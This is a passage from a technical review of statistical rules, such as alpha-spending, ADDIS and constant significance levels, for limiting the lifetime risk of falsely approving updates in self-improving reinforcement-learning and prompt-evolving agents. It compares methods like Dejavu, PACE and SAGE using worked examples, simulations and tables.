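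A run of refusals has the opposite effect. If no candidate ever passes, the loop stays in its first stream and can use only the first injection, which is half the budget. Its levels fall to about a quarter of those in the plain series. The growing store of trajectories partly offsets this, because a candidate late in a stream can start with a large sample.

An approval after a long run of refusals adds little to the next test's level. Suppose the first four candidates fail and the fifth passes, at level 0.0009. The reserve fraction for the second stream is then 5/7, so its first test gets 2/7 of the 0.0125 injection (about 0.0036) plus the 0.0009 from the approved update, or 0.0045 in total. The plain series would give the same test 0.0018. Alpha-investing would add its full reward for the same approval, however low the level had fallen.

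### Why the streams stay within δ

The proof adds up an error bound for each stream until the first false approval. A stream's total is the sum of all its levels, including those for retries that never happen. By the union bound, the probability that the stream ends in a false approval is at most the sum of the levels of its unsafe candidates, and so at most its total. The unused retries must count because the data that would decide a retry also determine whether the stream reaches it.

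If a stream ends in a correct approval, the candidate that passed was safe, so its level is left out of the sum. The charge for this stream is therefore at most its total minus the level it passes on. The next stream's total is its own injection plus the passed level. When the charges are summed, each passed level is subtracted once and added once, so only the injections remain, and they sum to at most δ. Averaging over all possible runs turns this into a bound on the probability of any false approval.

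Suppose that δ = 0.075, the first two candidates are correctly approved, and the third stream ends in a false approval. The first stream's total is 0.0375. It passes 0.0188 to the second stream, so its charge is 0.0188. The second stream's total is 0.0125 + 0.0188 = 0.0313. It passes 0.0271 to the third, so its charge is 0.0042. The third stream's total is 0.0063 + 0.0271 = 0.0333, all of which is charged. The charges sum to 0.0563, which equals the sum of the first three injections. The levels of the three tests sum to 0.0776, which is more than the entire budget.

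The proof allows other reserves and other series of injections, as long as the operator fixes a stream's levels before its data arrive and the levels add up to no more than the injection plus the level passed on. It also allows any anytime-valid test that holds for levels and candidates fixed before the data arrive. The initial policy needs separate evidence of safety, for which Tangri and Calliess allow another 0.025 of failure probability. The probability that the loop ever runs an unsafe policy is then at most 0.10.

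Dejavu can also abandon a test early when the remaining data are unlikely to be enough for approval. Stopping early can miss a good candidate but cannot cause a false approval, so it uses none of the lifetime failure budget.

### What the experiments tested

Tangri and Calliess ran Dejavu on three simulated control tasks, with a second simulator standing in for the real world. In the first task, a two-legged running robot must stay below a speed limit. In the second, a robot must reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and in the third, an agent must cross a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. They deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. For example, the success parameter for moves on the lake was 0.50 in the training simulator and between 0.30 and 0.40 in the second simulator. They ran each method with 20 random seeds per task.

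They compared Dejavu with three other methods:

- HCPI, the high-confidence policy improvement method of Thomas and colleagues
- SPiDR, which trains in varied simulations with a penalty for uncertain outcomes and installs every new policy without a test
- CPO, short for constrained policy optimization, which learns directly in the real environment and tries to limit the cost of each update

Dejavu stayed within its lifetime limit on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other two methods that remained safe, HCPI and SPiDR. HCPI hardly improved on the initial policy. CPO earned the most reward but often installed policies that exceeded the cost limit. SPiDR used no real-world data to train its policies, but Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty separately for each task with trial runs in the real environment. Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million of its 10 million permitted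 steps on the running task and 0.8 million of 1 million on the lake task.

These results support Dejavu as a whole but provide little evidence about the fallback rule. HCPI tested every candidate at a level of 0.075, with no lifetime budget. Dejavu's levels can never exceed about 0.048, so its schedule was stricter at every test. Dejavu's advantage must have come from other differences, such as training candidates for about four million steps in simulation, keeping them close to the incumbent, or using a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Tangri and Calliess report no run of Dejavu with a different schedule. They allowed at most 40 or 50 tests per run, so they could also have split the budget equally. Over 50 tests, an equal split would have given each test a level of 0.0015, more than Dejavu gives the fifth candidate when the first four fail.

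Twenty runs per task are also too few to check a 10% limit closely. Even if none of the 20 runs had installed an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

The proof of the guarantee requires that no importance weight ever reach Dejavu's cap of about 2.7, but some weights did. Capping lowers the estimated cost, which makes approval too easy. Tangri and Calliess found that, on average, 80% of the total weight remained after capping on the running task, 92% on the navigation task and 98% on the lake, where the proof requires 100%.

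They also derive an upper bound on the resulting bias. If the 20% loss on the running task were the same at every time step, the estimated cost could be too low by as much as 20, while the safety limit was 5. The actual bias may have been far smaller, but the good safety record on this task is an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

### Using the p-values of earlier tests

Fallback and closed alpha-spending use only whether earlier candidates passed. Tian and Ramdas obtained much larger gains from ADDIS-Spending, which also uses the p-values. ADDIS is short for "adaptive discarding". "Adaptive" refers to the counter described earlier, which skips p-values at or below a threshold λ. "Discarding" means that the counter also skips p-values above a higher threshold τ, because they mostly come from candidates too poor to have much chance of approval. The counter therefore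 advances only when a p-value falls between the two thresholds.

In exchange, the operator must multiply every level by τ − λ. Suppose τ = 0.8, λ = 0.2, δ = 0.05, the series is δ/(k(k+1)), and only three of the first ten p-values fell between the thresholds. The counter is then 4 for the eleventh test, which gets a level of 0.6 × 0.05/20 = 0.0015, compared with 0.00038 under the plain series. But the multiplier lowers the first test's level from 0.025 to 0.015.

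The method requires unsafe candidates' p-values to be "uniformly conservative", meaning that among those at or below any threshold τ, at most a fraction x may lie below xτ. For example, among p-values of at most 0.6, no more than half may be below 0.3. An unsafe candidate is then at most α_k/(τ − λ) times as likely to pass at level α_k as to have a p-value between λ and τ. Deducting α_k/(τ − λ) from the failure budget each time a p-value lands in that range therefore covers the risk on average. Standard one-sided tests of a normal mean meet the requirement, but an operator who uses a bootstrap or another approximate test would have to check it.

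Tian and Ramdas also assume independent p-values, but they relax this assumption for tests that depend only on the last few. If a test may depend on the previous L tests, the operator counts all L as if their p-values had fallen between the thresholds. In a stream like Dejavu's, L would cover every earlier test against the same incumbent, so the method could save nothing within the stream.

Shared data can undermine ADDIS-Spending because a small p-value may reflect luck that also affects the next test. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* illustrates this with two ineffective treatments whose z-statistics are positively correlated. The correlation is 0.5 when both treatments are compared with the same control group and all groups are the same size. If the first treatment then has a p-value of 0.1, the chance that the second passes a test at level 0.025 is about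 6.4%. Under the adaptive rule, the first result counts as a sign of a good treatment and uses none of the budget, even though it makes a false approval of the second treatment more likely.

Simulations suggest that the effect can be small with moderate thresholds. Yao and colleagues simulated platform trials of 20 treatments with a shared control group, using their version of ADDIS-Spending for treatments with several interim looks. With τ = 0.8, λ = 0.2 and a target of 0.05, the familywise error rate was between 0.038 and 0.049 in every setting, even when all the treatments ran at the same time. With τ = 1, λ = 0.5 and a steeper series, the rate exceeded the target in some settings, especially when all the treatments ran at the same time. An operator who reuses test data would therefore need to simulate the particular design to check that the limit holds.

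The gain in power depended on how accurately the operator could predict the number of treatments. Yao and colleagues compared their method with an equal split of the budget over the largest number of treatments the trial might include, with suitable boundaries for the interim looks. In trials that tested 15 treatments, 40% of which worked, their method had higher power only when that maximum was above about 20. The equal split did better when the maximum was close to 15.

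For tests that share data in unknown ways, *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* replaces the all-or-nothing counter with a gradual deduction. The operator resamples a small part of the data, typically √n of n observations, and bases the deduction on how often the p-value from such a small sample would exceed λ. With 10,000 observations and λ = 0.5, a candidate with a z-statistic of 0 uses its full level. One that reaches a z of 2 by luck still uses 84%, whereas the adaptive counter would deduct nothing. A candidate with a z of 4, which would pass most of the tests discussed here, uses 69%. The deduction becomes negligible only for overwhelming evidence, such as a z of 30, where it is about 0.3%. As samples grow, luck affects the deductions less and less, so the method controls the familywise error rate for any finite number of tests, whatever their dependence. This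 guarantee is approximate for finite samples.

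## Testing every update at the same level

The rules described so far all limit errors over the whole sequence by lowering the level of later tests, at least after a run of refusals. An operator can instead test every candidate at one constant level, such as 0.05, with no shared budget.

### The case for a constant level

With a constant level, the thousandth candidate faces the same test as the first. At a level of 0.05, a candidate with a gain of 0.1 needs about 2,110 pairs of results for a 90% chance of passing the Hoeffding test described earlier. Under the series δ/(k(k+1)) with δ = 0.05, the thousandth candidate would need about 6,310 pairs for the same chance.

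The expected number of false approvals is still at most the level times the number of tests, so a hundred tests at 0.05 produce at most five on average. Five mistakes may be acceptable if the loop finds many real improvements in the same period, especially if the operator can undo the mistakes. But nothing limits the share of approvals that are false. Suppose 90 of the 100 candidates are bad and half of the ten good ones pass. Then up to 4.5 bad candidates are approved on average, along with five good ones, so almost half of the approvals can be false.

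Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, point out that making more decisions raises the chance of at least one mistake, but that this alone is no reason to make each decision differently. In their economic model, a regulator sets test levels so that a researcher with only useless treatments gains nothing by testing them. If a test costs the researcher a twentieth of what an approval is worth, a useless treatment tested at level 0.05 earns back exactly its cost on average. If every further test costs as much as the first, this stays true for any number of tests, and the level needs no correction. If further tests are free, a hundred useless treatments tested at that level would bring in five approvals on average for the cost of one test, so the regulator must divide the level by the number of tests. Viviano and colleagues estimate that drug trials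 fall between these cases. If 5% is right for one test, the level should be 3.2% for two and 2.6% for three, approaching 1.4% as the number grows.

By this reasoning, a constant level suits a loop that must collect fresh test data for every candidate better than one that can easily test many candidates on the same data. But the model only removes the incentive to submit useless candidates and does not cap the probability that one of them eventually passes.

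Medical practice offers some support for a constant level. When several drugs share one control group, the FDA generally does not recommend correcting for the number of drugs. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* reports the usual argument that nobody would correct if each drug had its own trial. It also reports that Freidlin and colleagues would correct for several doses of one drug but not for distinct drugs. *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* found that most publicly funded British trials with several treatments make no correction. This custom is weak evidence for a constant level, because 38% of the trials reviewed did not mention the issue.

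Successive policies are usually variants of one system, so they are more like doses of one drug than like distinct drugs. Unlike drugs in a trial, they also depend on one another. If each candidate has to beat the incumbent, approving a harmful policy makes the next candidate's test easier to pass.

Even where a correction is appropriate, it need not split the significance level equally among the tests, as a Bonferroni correction does. In simulations, Robertson (2022, *Online error control for platform trials*) found that online rules could have a substantially lower familywise error rate than uncorrected testing and noticeably more power than Bonferroni.

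An operator who cares only about average performance may want an even looser test than 0.05. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, studied product experiments at Netflix and proposed adopting a change whenever its expected gain, given the data and the record of past experiments, is positive. If true gains follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the experiment measures a gain with standard error s, the change needs a z-statistic above −μs/τ². If the average idea does harm equal to half of τ, and s equals τ, the threshold is z = 0.5, a one-sided level of 0.31. Sudijono and colleagues found that, ignoring costs, the best levels for Netflix's own programmes were markedly above 0.05.

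Their basic rule lets a gain cancel a loss of the same size, which is reasonable for subscriptions but not for injuries. They also let the operator give losses extra weight, which makes the test stricter. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, likewise found that 0.05 may be too strict for some experiments at eBay. But they suggest that companies may keep it as a rough safeguard against testing variant after variant of a failed idea until one passes, which is similar to how a policy loop tests variants.

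### PACE

Most agents that rewrite their own prompts, skills or code use greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that scores higher than the current version on a small set of held-out problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes replacing this rule with an anytime-valid test at a constant significance level.

PACE runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same problems and ignores those that both solve or both fail. It starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the candidate solves a problem, and multiplies it by 0.5 when only the incumbent does. If the candidate is no better, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each problem that counts, so the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. PACE approves the candidate when the score reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. If the tenth test used the level δ/(k(k+1)), its threshold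 would be 2,200, which takes 19 wins in a row.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed changes to their instructions. Each gate used the same 40 development problems in every round, and ZayxShawn later judged its decisions on a separate set of 120. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, known improvement. Over five runs with each of two models, greedy acceptance averaged three or more changes per run, and 30–42% of them were false. PACE made one change per run, which was always the real improvement. With the smaller model, both methods raised accuracy by 57 percentage points, and PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations.

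In a second experiment, the models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. Over three runs with each of three models, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them were false. PACE made only two changes across all nine runs combined, and the reported rates imply that both were false. An online rule for controlling the false discovery rate made none.

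ZayxShawn nevertheless argues against such corrections because they can miss real gains. The evidence comes from a few further runs with the planted instruction, three per setting. At an overall level of 0.01, the online rule never found the improvement. With only 20 development problems, it gained 41 points on average, while PACE gained 58. These runs show that one schedule was too strict in two difficult settings. ZayxShawn raises the same objection to alpha-spending but did not test an alpha-spending rule.

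A rough calculation suggests that such a rule would have found the large improvement. A gain of 57 points on 40 problems is about 23 wins. With no losses, the score would reach about 11,200, enough to pass any of the first 23 tests under δ/(k(k+1)) with δ = 0.05. The objection is stronger for smaller gains. In another run, the planted instruction lowered performance by only about 18 points, or about seven wins. PACE requires eight wins and still captured most of the gain on average. The series would require ten even at the first test.

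A larger test set can make up for the lower level, and the required size grows slowly. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) uses a shared budget to validate updates to AI systems that analyse studies. In its example, the thousandth update needs 4,050 simulated studies per scenario, compared with 1,414 for the first.

ZayxShawn also objects that a Bonferroni correction or alpha-spending "must know the number of tests in advance". This is true of an equal split and of error-spending functions with a planned end, but not of summable schedules such as δ/(k(k+1)), which Wu and colleagues recommend when the number of tests is unknown. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent whose changes must all pass anytime-valid tests against a fixed error budget. Wu and colleagues say that one of the agent's components reuses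 their spending rule, which has no planned end.

PACE's guarantee covers each candidate separately, as ZayxShawn acknowledges, so the risk of at least one false approval still grows with the number of tests. Even the guarantee for one candidate requires that a candidate no better than the version it would replace have at most a 50% chance of winning each untied problem. If the proposer has used earlier results on the same 40 problems, it may have fitted the candidate to them, in which case that chance can exceed 50%. ZayxShawn treats this as an empirical question. Five approvals without an error are a small sample for settling it, since they are compatible with a true error share of up to 45%.

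Another constant-level gate did much better than greedy acceptance. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests each edit to an agent's written instructions at a fixed level and limits how many previously solved problems the edit may break. Across five benchmarks and four models, SAGE broke fewer solved problems than greedy acceptance in 19 of 20 settings and tied in the other, and it had the highest final score in all 20. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a shared budget.

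However, accounting for errors across rounds does not necessarily mean finding fewer improvements. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of approved updates whose loss reaches a set tolerance. Across three benchmarks and two models, their method raised scores by an average of 24.84 percentage points, more than PACE and the other statistical gates they compared it with. Part of this advantage may come from an easier test, since the test requires only evidence that a candidate is not much worse than the incumbent. The small losses it permits can accumulate.

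### Constant and shared budgets in the same simulation

Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches using 2,000 simulated loops of 40 rounds in each of four settings. In each round, a candidate had a 30% chance of no effect, a 20% chance of a 0.05 gain, and initially a 25% chance of a larger gain. Otherwise, it had a loss of 0.10. In two settings, larger gains became more common as the policy improved. Each candidate had to pass a screen of four observations before moving to an anytime-valid test with at most 512 more. One version of the loop ran every test at level 0.05, and the other divided a budget of 0.05 across its tests using δ/(k(k+1)). The table gives the percentage of runs with any false approval, and the other columns give averages per run.

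| Larger gain | Success breeds success | Budget | Runs with a false approval | Improvements approved | Observation pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no | constant | 3.95% | 5.36 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | no | shared | 0.15% | 5.03 | 7,135 |
| 0.25 | yes | constant | 3.35% | 7.54 | 5,969 |
| 0.25 | yes | shared | 0.20% | 7.09 | 7,689 |
| 0.10 | no | constant | 3.95% | 1.30 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | no | shared | 0.15% | 0.32 | 6,737 |
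| 0.10 | yes | constant | 3.90% | 1.35 | 6,554 |
| 0.10 | yes | shared | 0.15% | 0.32 | 6,750 |

The shared budget lost about 6% of the improvements when the larger gains were 0.25 and about three quarters of them when the larger gains were 0.10. For a gain of 0.10, the test's power stayed at 28.7% with the constant level, but with the shared budget it fell from 23.6% at the first test to 1.0% at the fortieth.

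Some of this loss comes from the test, which was poorly tuned for small gains, and some from the schedule. Wu and colleagues spread the budget over an infinite series of tests, although the loop had only 40 rounds. Splitting the budget equally across those rounds would have given each test a level of 0.00125, more than the series gives from the sixth test onwards.

Between 98.7% and 100% of the reduction in errors under the shared budget came from runs whose only false approvals were changes with no effect on the measured score. The constant level led to a harmful approval in at most one run out of 2,000 in each setting, and the shared budget led to none. If the incumbent is safe and an operator defines a false approval as installing an unsafe policy, approving a change with no effect on safety is not an error. By using the shared budget, that operator would have given up improvements in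 these simulations for almost no reduction in risk.

But the simulations contained no slightly harmful candidates. Every harmful one had a loss of 0.10 and so had about a 0.03% chance of passing the test at level 0.05. A candidate with a loss of 0.01 would have about a 0.75% chance, compared with about 1% for one with no effect. A training procedure that often produces slightly worse policies would therefore cause many more harmful approvals. These may be tolerable if the loss is a slightly lower average score, but may not be if it is a slightly higher rate of serious accidents.

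In another experiment, Wu and colleagues let a program choose how finely to divide an interval when calculating integrals. They again ran 2,000 loops of 40 rounds at each of two accuracy requirements. Under the looser requirement, installing every candidate that passed a screen of eight observations led to a harmful approval in 76.5% of loops. Neither the constant level nor the shared budget produced a false approval, and their final success rates were 77.68% and 77.66%. The shared budget used 8% more data than the constant level. Under the stricter requirement, none of the three methods made an error.

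The constant level had low error rates in the first four settings, but the rates would be higher in a longer loop. About 12 of the 40 candidates in a run had no effect, and about four of those got through the screen. If each of the four had passed the test with probability 5%, the maximum at this level, about 17% of runs would have contained a false approval. The observed rate was below 4% because candidates with no effect passed the test much less than 5% of the time. Even at that rate, a loop of 1,750 rounds, a year at Composer's fastest pace, would have about an 83% chance of at least one false approval. With the shared budget, the chance would stay at or below 5% however long the loop ran.

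## Whether to spend the budget early or late

An operator who shares one budget among updates must decide which updates get the larger levels. Front-loaded schedules, such as the scaled inverse square, give larger levels to the first updates, while back-loaded ones, such as the O'Brien–Fleming type, give them to the last. Both keep the lifetime risk within δ, but the choice affects how many improvements pass, how soon and how much data they need.

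### The case for each side

An approved improvement stays in use, so in a loop of ten updates, a gain approved at the first update benefits ten periods, while the same gain approved at the tenth benefits only one. Bax and colleagues similarly note that stopping a single A/B test early brings the better version to market sooner or, in medicine, gives the control group a useful treatment sooner. Early approvals may also lead to better candidates later, as in the simulations by Wu and colleagues, where successes led to further successes. A programme can also lose its funding, or a new system can replace the old one, before the operator has used the budget saved for later.

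The usual argument for saving the budget is that the large, easy gains come first in training. Later gains would then be smaller and need more data to detect, so a higher significance level would be worth more at a late test. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In the image-classifier run by Wu and colleagues, the first candidate beat its parent by 11.9 percentage points on the test images and the second fell 0.02 points short, but that is one run with two updates. In other loops, one improvement may make larger ones possible.

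An unsafe policy approved at the first update may stay in use for the whole programme, but a lifetime failure budget counts it as one false approval, the same as an error at the last update. An operator who cares how long an unsafe policy stays in use therefore has a reason to keep the early test levels low, which weakens the case for early spending.

### The allocation that needs the least data

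If the operator must certify all K updates and can collect as much data as each one needs, a short calculation gives the best levels. In the sample-size formula that Wu and colleagues state, the leading term is proportional to ln(1/α_k) divided by the square of the gain. So suppose that update k needs about c_k · ln(1/α_k) observations, where c_k is larger for smaller gains. The task is to minimise

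c₁ ln(1/α₁) + c₂ ln(1/α₂) + … + c_K ln(1/α_K)

with levels that sum to δ.

Raising α_k by a tiny amount ε saves about ε · c_k/α_k observations. If this ratio were higher for one update than for another, moving some of the level to the first would reduce the total. At the minimum, the ratio must therefore be the same for every update, which gives

α_k = δ · c_k/(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K)

If all updates have the same gain, they get equal shares of the budget. If the gain halves with each update, c_k quadruples, and five updates get 1/341, 4/341, 16/341, 64/341 and 256/341 of the budget. The table applies this to gains that fall from 0.4 to 0.025, with δ = 0.05. The numbers of pairs come from the full Hoeffding formula with 90% power.

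| Update | Gain | Pairs needed at equal levels of 0.01 | Level from the formula | Pairs needed at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 168 | 0.00015 | 252 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 671 | 0.00059 | 901 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2,684 | 0.0023 | 3,165 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 10,736 | 0.0094 | 10,823 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 42,946 | 0.0375 | 35,467 |
| Total | | 57,205 | 0.05 | 50,608 |

The first four tests each need more data than they would under equal levels, but the fifth needs so much less that the total falls by 12%. The O'Brien–Fleming-type schedule needs about 52,500 pairs, close to the minimum, while the series δ/(k(k+1)) needs about 68,800. If an operator expected the gains to halve but all five were 0.1, the levels in the table would require 17% more data than an equal split.

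The formula requires the operator to know the gains in advance. It gives no extra weight to early approval, so an approval at the first update counts no more than one at the fifth. It also treats every update as worth certifying, even though the last one brings the smallest gain and uses 70% of the data.

The calculation also leaves out the chance that the programme ends early. Let s_k be the probability that the programme reaches update k. The expected amount of data used on that update is s_k · c_k · ln(1/α_k), so the best levels are proportional to s_k · c_k. If the gains are equal and each update has a 10% chance of being the last, each level should be 10% lower than the one before. This is the geometric schedule from Bax and colleagues, with a withdrawal rate equal to the chance of ending.

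Shrinking gains and an uncertain end have opposite effects, and the formula shows when they balance. If each gain is 5% smaller than the last, c_k grows by about 11% per update. A 10% chance of ending after each update almost exactly cancels this growth, which leaves the levels nearly equal. If each gain is half the last, equal levels are best only when the chance of ending after each update is 75%.

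### Ten updates with the same amount of data

Many operators cannot collect more data whenever a level is low. Suppose instead that each of ten candidates gets 2,000 pairs of results and that δ = 0.05. The Hoeffding test then approves a candidate with a probability of at least 90% if its gain reaches

√(2/2,000) · (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln 10)

The table gives this gain under four schedules. Three cover a declared horizon of ten updates, and the fourth, the inverse-square schedule, has no fixed horizon.

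| Schedule | Update 1 | Update 4 | Update 5 | Update 10 | Update 20 | Budget used by update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.121 | none | 40% |
| Inverse square | 0.107 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.145 | 87% |
| Pocock type | 0.118 | 0.120 | 0.121 | 0.124 | none | 52% |
| O'Brien–Fleming type | 0.194 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.115 | none | 4% |

The inverse-square schedule's level at the tenth test is a hundredth of its level at the first, but the smallest gain it can detect is only 29% larger, because that gain depends on the level through the square root of a logarithm. The exception is the first test of the O'Brien–Fleming-type schedule, where the level is below one billionth and the gain must be at least 0.194 to be detected.

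If the programme ends after update 4, the O'Brien–Fleming-type schedule leaves 96% of its budget unused, and each of its four tests is less sensitive than the equal split's. The inverse-square schedule is more sensitive than the equal split at the first two updates, where it can detect gains of 0.107 and 0.118, but slightly less sensitive by the third. An operator who knew the programme would end early could have run each of the four tests at a level of 0.0125 and detected a gain of 0.114 every time.

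If the programme continues to update 20, the three schedules with a declared horizon have no budget left after the tenth test. The inverse square can still approve candidates, but only those with gains of about 0.14 or more. If the operator learns of the extension early, after four updates, the O'Brien–Fleming type still has 0.048 of the budget left. Splitting this over the other sixteen tests lets each detect a gain of 0.124. The inverse square has only 0.0067 left, and the same split lets each test detect a gain of 0.136.

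### Counting the periods that benefit

A second calculation accounts for how long an improvement stays in use, which the smallest detectable gain does not measure. Suppose every candidate has the same real gain and its z-statistic is normally distributed around 3, so a test at level 0.005 approves it 66% of the time. Each approved gain earns one point in the period when it enters use and one in every later period. The table gives the expected number of points.

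| Schedule | Ends at update 4 | Ends at update 10 | Continues to update 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal over ten updates | 6.6 | 36.5 | 103.0 |
| Inverse square | 7.4 | 32.8 | 99.5 |
| Pocock type over ten updates | 7.0 | 37.2 | 103.1 |
| O'Brien–Fleming type over ten updates | 1.5 | 21.9 | 74.5 |

The value of time favours early spending, but only mildly. The best schedule for ten updates scores 37.6 points. Its levels fall from about 0.0089 to 0.0009, roughly in proportion to the number of periods left. The Pocock-type schedule comes within 1% of that score. The inverse-square schedule is too steep. It is a better choice than the equal split only if the operator is at least about 83% sure that the programme will end at update 4 rather than update 10.

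Even over twenty updates, the equal split and the Pocock type stay slightly ahead of the inverse square, although they yield no approvals after the tenth update. Their already installed improvements keep adding points, while the inverse square's late approvals are few and have little time left to add points.

The case for front-loading is stronger when the tests are weaker. If the z-statistics average 1 instead of 3, the inverse-square schedule gains 3.5 points over ten updates and the equal split gains 3.2. Such weak candidates have almost no chance of passing at a small significance level, so it is better to concentrate the budget on the early tests, whose approvals would count the longest. But few candidates are approved under any schedule, so more data per test would help far more.

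All these figures assume that the gains don't shrink over time or interact. If they do shrink and each test has a fixed amount of data, later approvals are worth less and harder to get.

### Slow decay pays only if the programme lasts

Because of the same trade-off, the best q for levels proportional to k^(−q) in Tian and Ramdas's model depends on the number of tests. If testing never stops, raising q lowers the expected number of correct approvals, so slower decay is always better. With a fixed number of tests, decay that is too slow reduces power.

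Two series, q = 2 (the inverse square) and the slower-declining q = 1.1, illustrate the effect when δ = 0.05 and every candidate deserves approval with an average z-statistic of 3. After four tests, the inverse square yields 2.7 approvals on average and the slower series 2.2. The slower series gives each test a higher significance level from the eighth onwards, but its total approvals don't catch up until about the 22nd. After 100 tests, it averages about 23 approvals against 16 for the inverse square.

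An operator who knew that there would be exactly 100 tests could do better still by splitting the budget equally, which would yield about 39 approvals. In this model, each equal increase in a test's level adds less power than the one before, so moving level from a test with more to a test with less always increases the expected total. Both endless series therefore yield far fewer approvals than would be possible with a known horizon.

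Tian and Ramdas recommend slow decay when the analyst has no information about the hypotheses. Their measure counts early and late approvals equally, so the advice suits an operator who expects many updates and only wants to maximise the number of correct approvals. Döhler and colleagues describe the problem as a trade-off between saving budget for late tests and making discoveries in the "not-too-distant future".

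An operator can move some budget to later tests without weakening the earlier ones, because some tests can produce only a few different p-values and cannot use their whole level. Suppose a test compares a candidate policy with the incumbent until there are ten problems on which exactly one of them succeeded. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent wins all ten with probability at most 1/1,024, or 0.00098, and at least nine with probability at most 0.0107. At a level of 0.005, the candidate passes only if it wins all ten, so the test uses at most 0.00098 of the budget and the other 0.0040 is available for later tests.

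The operator can also spend the unused part of each test's level early or late. Döhler and colleagues call giving the whole unused amount to the next test "greedy" and warn that the levels may then fall too abruptly over a long sequence. In a simulated sequence of 300 tests, spreading each unused amount over the next 100 tests gave steadier levels and some additional discoveries. Both methods keep the familywise error rate within δ if the operator knows beforehand how much of its level each test can use.

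### When late tests cannot get more data

With a capped sample, power falls quickly under a front-loaded series. The table gives the power Wu and colleagues calculated at the levels 0.05/(k(k+1)), for a gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations. The last column gives the highest power any test could have with the same level, cap and win-or-loss data.

| Test number | Level | Power of their test | Upper bound for any test |
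|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 0.000030 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The upper bound comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. For data of this kind, the most powerful test at a given level counts the wins in all 512 observations and approves the candidate if the count is high enough. Stopping earlier or weighting the observations differently cannot give higher power.

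The gap between the two columns comes from the test, which multiplies a running score by 1.2 after a win and 0.8 after a loss. A candidate with a gain of 0.10 wins 55% of the time, just too rarely for the logarithm of this score to grow on average, so the candidate passes only through a lucky run. Wu and colleagues also tried a mixture of six bet sizes, some much smaller, but it did worse, with a power of 17.5% at the first test and 1.7% at the tenth.

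A better test would therefore help a lot at the start, but it would still leave the fortieth test with little power. A normal approximation suggests that even the most powerful test would need about 2,800 observations to reach 90% power at the fortieth test, compared with about 1,050 at the first. Splitting the budget equally over 40 tests would raise the upper bound on power at the fortieth from 4% to about 22%, and lower it at the first from 62% to the same 22%.

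With a cap on the sample, it is also no longer sensible to give the smallest gains the largest levels. Tian and Ramdas derive the levels that maximise the expected number of correct approvals when candidates differ in strength. Let m be the average z-statistic of a candidate if it deserves approval. When all candidates are equally likely to deserve it, the best threshold for the z-statistic is

m/2 + L/m

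where L is a constant chosen so that the levels sum to δ. The threshold is high when m is large, because a strong candidate passes anyway. It is also high when m is small, because a very weak candidate would probably fail even at a generous level. The largest levels go to candidates in between.

The next table applies this to five deserving candidates, each with half the gain of the one before and the same amount of data. It compares the result with an equal split and with the earlier formula for minimising data. Each cell gives the level, then the power.

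| Average z-statistic | Equal split | Least data | Most approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0100, 100% | 0.00015, 100% | 0.00001, 100% |
| 4 | 0.0100, 95% | 0.00059, 77% | 0.0074, 94% |
| 2 | 0.0100, 37% | 0.0023, 20% | 0.0303, 55% |
| 1 | 0.0100, 9% | 0.0094, 9% | 0.0122, 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.0100, 3% | 0.0375, 10% | 0.00009, 0.1% |
| Expected approvals | 2.45 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

The allocation that needs the least data when samples are unlimited does worst when the sample size is fixed, because it gives three quarters of the budget to a candidate that will probably fail anyway. The argument for saving budget for late updates because their gains are small therefore depends on the operator being able to collect more data for them. If the operator can't, most of the budget should go to updates whose approval is in real doubt, whether early or late. The best levels in the table rise and then fall,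 and Tian and Ramdas likewise note that the optimal sequence does not have to decrease steadily.

An operator can use this idea without knowing the whole sequence in advance. Once L is fixed, the operator can estimate m for each new candidate from development data, read off the level before the test begins, and stop when the budget runs out. With L = 1.75, as in the table, a candidate with an estimated m of 2 gets a level of 0.030, and one with an estimated m of 4 gets 0.0074. A bad estimate can waste the budget but cannot break the limit on lifetime risk. Estimates tend to be too high for candidates chosen because they did well on the same development data. In the image-classifier run, the second candidate's gain of 0.43 percentage points on the development images vanished in the test.

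## Whether a finite budget brings improvement to a halt

Every endless schedule lowers its significance levels towards zero, and if each test uses the same amount of data, power falls towards zero too. Improvement can still continue if power falls slowly enough. If the k-th candidate passes with probability 1/k, approvals become rare but never stop, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If it passes with probability 1/k², the expected number of approvals over all time is only about 1.6. Two proofs from 2026 show that, under certain conditions, a finite failure budget also makes the expected number of approvals finite.

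### The halting theorem

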